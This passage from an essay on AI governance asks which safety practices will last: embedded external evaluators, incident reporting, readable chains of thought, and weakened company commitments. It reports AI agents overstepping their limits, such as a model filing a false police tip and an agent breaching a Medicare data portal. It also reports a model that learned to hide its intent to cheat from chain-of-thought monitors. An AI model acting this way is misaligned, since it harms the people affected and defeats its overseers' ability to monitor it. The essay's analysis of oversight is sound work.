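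These arrangements are too new to show that the practice will last. Anthropic's earlier dealings with METR are better evidence. METR reviewed the company's February risk report in May and its August report in November. It also published an update to the May review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. Each review gives METR's staff experience they can use in the next, and trained people and routines can make a practice last.

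Anthropic also moved quickly. Its chief executive promised embedded evaluators in September, and METR's team was in place by mid-October. A company can therefore give outside evaluators access within weeks, but finding enough people who know what to look for takes longer. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build that capacity. The third premise is therefore false for access but probably true for expertise.

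OpenAI's pilots with outside evaluators are weaker than what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Altman pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI's November announcement didn't mention that pledge and cited the White House Accord, an agreement in which companies promised to work with outside evaluators. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but says OpenAI appears to be retreating from the stronger commitment.

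The evaluators have been open about the limits on their access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the deal. Apollo may need that right soon, because EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

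Vaughan's work suggests watching what people come to accept. A committee of the British Parliament asked for the evidence that Anthropic had redacted from METR's November report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter on 4 December. White acknowledged that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and said the company is still assessing this trade-off.

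One heavily redacted report is much better than none. But if the next five are just as heavily redacted and nobody objects, both sides may come to see it as normal that outsiders can't verify independent checks. METR's right to say when redactions affect its findings offers some protection, because it lets readers know that relevant material is missing.

### Incident reports and a false police tip

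Companies have also started to publish their failures. By 16 October, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune. A week earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which is the kind of change that reporting is supposed to lead to.

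One of Anthropic's cases shows that the practice still needs much improvement. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, and Fortune quoted the police as calling the delay "unacceptable".

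A pilot who wants the FAA's protection has ten days to file a report. The comparison is a little unfair, because pilots usually know when they have made a mistake, while an AI company has to find one among a huge number of automated actions. Companies therefore need to practise detection. Anthropic published the case, so it seems to have formed the habit of disclosing problems before the habit of noticing them promptly. In two months, a more capable model could do serious damage, or its successor could enter training.

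OpenAI had a similar delay in a more serious case. One of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, Information Age reported.

Law could make prompt reporting harder to abandon. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. However, these deadlines start only when the company discovers the incident, and the definition covers grave events, so a spam tip would almost certainly not qualify. Yet minor cases are the ones staff can practise on, and most of the reports NASA receives also describe events in which nobody was hurt.

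### Keeping models' reasoning readable

Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. Developers can read this "chain of thought", or have another model read it, to look for signs of deception. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from several rival companies, called this a fragile opportunity and asked developers to preserve it.

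Part of the practice is to avoid punishing models for what they write in their reasoning. When OpenAI researchers trained a model in 2025 not to express any intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and often cheated anyway. Such training can therefore make misbehavior harder to detect without stopping it.

This practice already has some support because abandoning it would mean redoing work that depends on it. Transluce's pilot includes access to raw chains of thought, and Apollo plans to test whether they would reveal an attempt to subvert safeguards. If OpenAI moved to a model that reasoned in unreadable numbers, much of this work would have to be redone. But the evaluators would do most of that extra work, while OpenAI would gain any improvement in performance.

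Ord puts more hope in moral norms. Scientists could probably clone a human being, he says, but mostly don't want to, and he thinks AI researchers could come to feel the same way about making a model's reasoning unreadable. Companies already seem reluctant to do it, and he thinks the norm will be harder to break the longer it survives. That is plausible, but cloning a person would not give a laboratory a commercial lead over its rivals, whereas unreadable reasoning might. The norm won't be seriously tested until companies stand to gain a lot by breaking it.

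### Commitments that companies weakened

Competition has already weakened several safety promises. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that governs its most dangerous models. It now lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first check that any such change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and would announce the change.

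TIME reported that Anthropic went further in February 2026 by dropping its 2023 promise not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

These changes are strong evidence against the first premise. Anthropic's promise, the best-known safety commitment in the industry, lasted less than three years. At that rate, a company's promises would be a poor foundation even for AI that arrives in 2030.

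The same revision of Anthropic's policy also introduced regular risk reports, which METR has since reviewed. The company therefore gave up a rule that might have forced it to stop and took on a duty to report. Reporting is easier than stopping, and a company can keep doing it while it competes. This suggests that competition weakens the most demanding commitments first. Companies can neglect easier ones too. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report on it.

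Written promises are also an unreliable guide to behaviour. Nine months after dropping its promise, Anthropic voluntarily delayed training its next model. White's letter describes the company's recent safety measures as "voluntary steps", so the company could also reverse them.

A habit inside one company has another weakness if AI arrives late, because a company that doesn't yet exist may be in the lead by then. Staff can take habits to a new company, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI, but they are less likely to take them to a state laboratory in China. To shape AI that arrives late, a practice has to spread through the profession or become law.

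### The danger of fitting the wrong technology

The strongest objection to building safety habits early is that they might outlast their usefulness. People who design safeguards for today's chatbots may be training a generation of inspectors to examine something that won't matter, and those inspectors will have a reason to keep examining it because their jobs and budgets will depend on it.

Nuclear power is a cautionary example of an early choice that lasted. The US Navy chose light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, to drive its submarines. Cowan (1990) argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that this gave the design a large head start when a civilian market appeared. Light water came to dominate that market, although Cowan says people considered it inferior to other designs. Engineers kept improving the reactors they already knew, so each new one was a sensible choice given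 the earlier ones.

Another version of Arthur's model shows how this can happen even if everyone has the same preferences. Puffert gives these values to each new user:

| Earlier users of the same technique | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 90 | 19 | 31 |

The first person chooses A, which makes A even better for the second, and nobody ever tries B. If everyone had chosen B instead, every user after the 30th would have been better off, and the group as a whole would have been better off after about 60 users. But someone would have had to foresee this and persuade the early users to accept a loss.

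David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes the general problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built their businesses and routines around the technology, and controlling it is slow and expensive. The dilemma is a problem for both sides of the timelines debate, since people who act now may control the wrong thing and people who wait may lose the ability to control anything.

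Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished version of an AI model, shortly before release. This habit suited the risks poorly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do damage inside the company developing it long before anyone outside used it.

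But the companies agreed to embedded evaluators within months of these incidents, even though evaluators had spent years building tests for finished models. It's reassuring that AI companies can drop an outdated practice so quickly, but they can probably drop a useful one just as fast.

### Whether general practices transfer better

Collingridge himself advised favoring decisions that can be easily corrected if they turn out to be wrong. Supporters of early habits can make a similar argument. Technical rules, such as a limit on computing power or a list of forbidden test results, depend on how AI works today, while reporting failures and letting independent people check them depend much less on the technology.

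A simple formula shows when an uncertain practice is worth starting. Let s be the chance that it lasts and f the chance that it will still fit. If it fits, it is worth B, but there is a chance q that people could have adopted it in time anyway. If it lasts without fitting, it does harm H. Leaving aside its present costs and benefits, the practice is worth

s × [f(1 − q)B − (1 − f)H].

This is positive if

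f > H / [(1 − q)B + H].

The chance that a practice lasts, s, affects how much good or harm to expect from it, but not whether the good outweighs the harm. In an invented example, the benefit of a good fit, B, is 10, and there is an even chance that people could adopt the practice later. If a poor fit would do harm of 1, the practice needs about a 17% chance of fitting for its expected benefit to match its expected harm. If a poor fit would do harm of 10, the practice needs about a 67% chance.

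An incident log is close to the first case. If it records the wrong details, staff lose some time but can add a new field. A licensing rule based on computing power could be closer to the second case if it kept small companies out of the market and let through a dangerous model that used little computing power.

Aviation supports the reply, since one reporting system has served several generations of aircraft. So does Apollo's argument for embedded evaluators, because many of the risks depend as much on a company's procedures and norms as on the model. Someone who has learned to ask whether monitoring covers every system, and who has the authority to stop a project, can ask the same question about a very different AI.

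A general practice can last and still fail because of its details. Credit rating agencies have provided outside checks on bonds for about a century. Since the 1970s, bond issuers have mostly paid for the ratings, which gives the agencies a reason to please them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. Because investors relied on those ratings, a check with bad incentives may have been worse than no check.

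Funding is one of the most important details to settle early. Anthropic says there is no settled system for funding embedded evaluation, nor any standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI will cover its computing costs. If companies choose and pay most evaluators for the next ten years, a large profession will depend on that arrangement and resist changing it.

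Independent checking might also be too slow for AI that improves itself. A four-month investigation is useful while models change every few months, but much less useful if a company produces a new generation every week. Evaluators would then need AI tools, and a way to verify that those tools were trustworthy. So even the most general practices are more useful in some futures than in others.

### Which foundations depend on the date

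The table applies the argument to the main kinds of safety foundation. The judgements are rough and assume that AI arriving by 2028 would closely resemble today's systems.

| Foundation | Arrival by 2028 | Arrival in 2035 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Useful within weeks | Useful, if law or custom keeps it going |
| Independent evaluators | Useful, because teams already exist | Useful, if they don't depend on the companies they check |
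| Control of access to model weights | Useful within months | Useful, though the methods will change |
| Readable reasoning | Very useful | Useful only if models still reason in words |
| Tests and limits designed for current models | Useful | Likely to be out of date |
| New training programmes and regulators | Mostly too late | Very useful |

The first three are worth starting under either forecast because they do some good now, and people can change the details without abandoning the practice. The case for incident reporting is the strongest, because it costs so little that it passes the cost threshold even if advanced AI is unlikely to arrive soon. The case would be stronger still if AI companies had a version of the FAA's bargain, in which prompt and honest reports of minor failures bring some protection from punishment.

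Whether AI reasoning stays readable depends on the technology, and therefore on when advanced AI arrives. Preserving readable reasoning now is still a good bet for anyone who expects a late arrival, since it could be harder to recover once lost. If enough tools and trained people come to rely on readable models, they may also give developers a reason to keep building them, as typists did for typewriter makers.

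Technical limits are useful mainly if advanced AI arrives early, so they need an expiry date more than other rules do. The duty to report incidents should instead continue by default, and a company or legislature that wants to stop the reporting should have to make its case in public.
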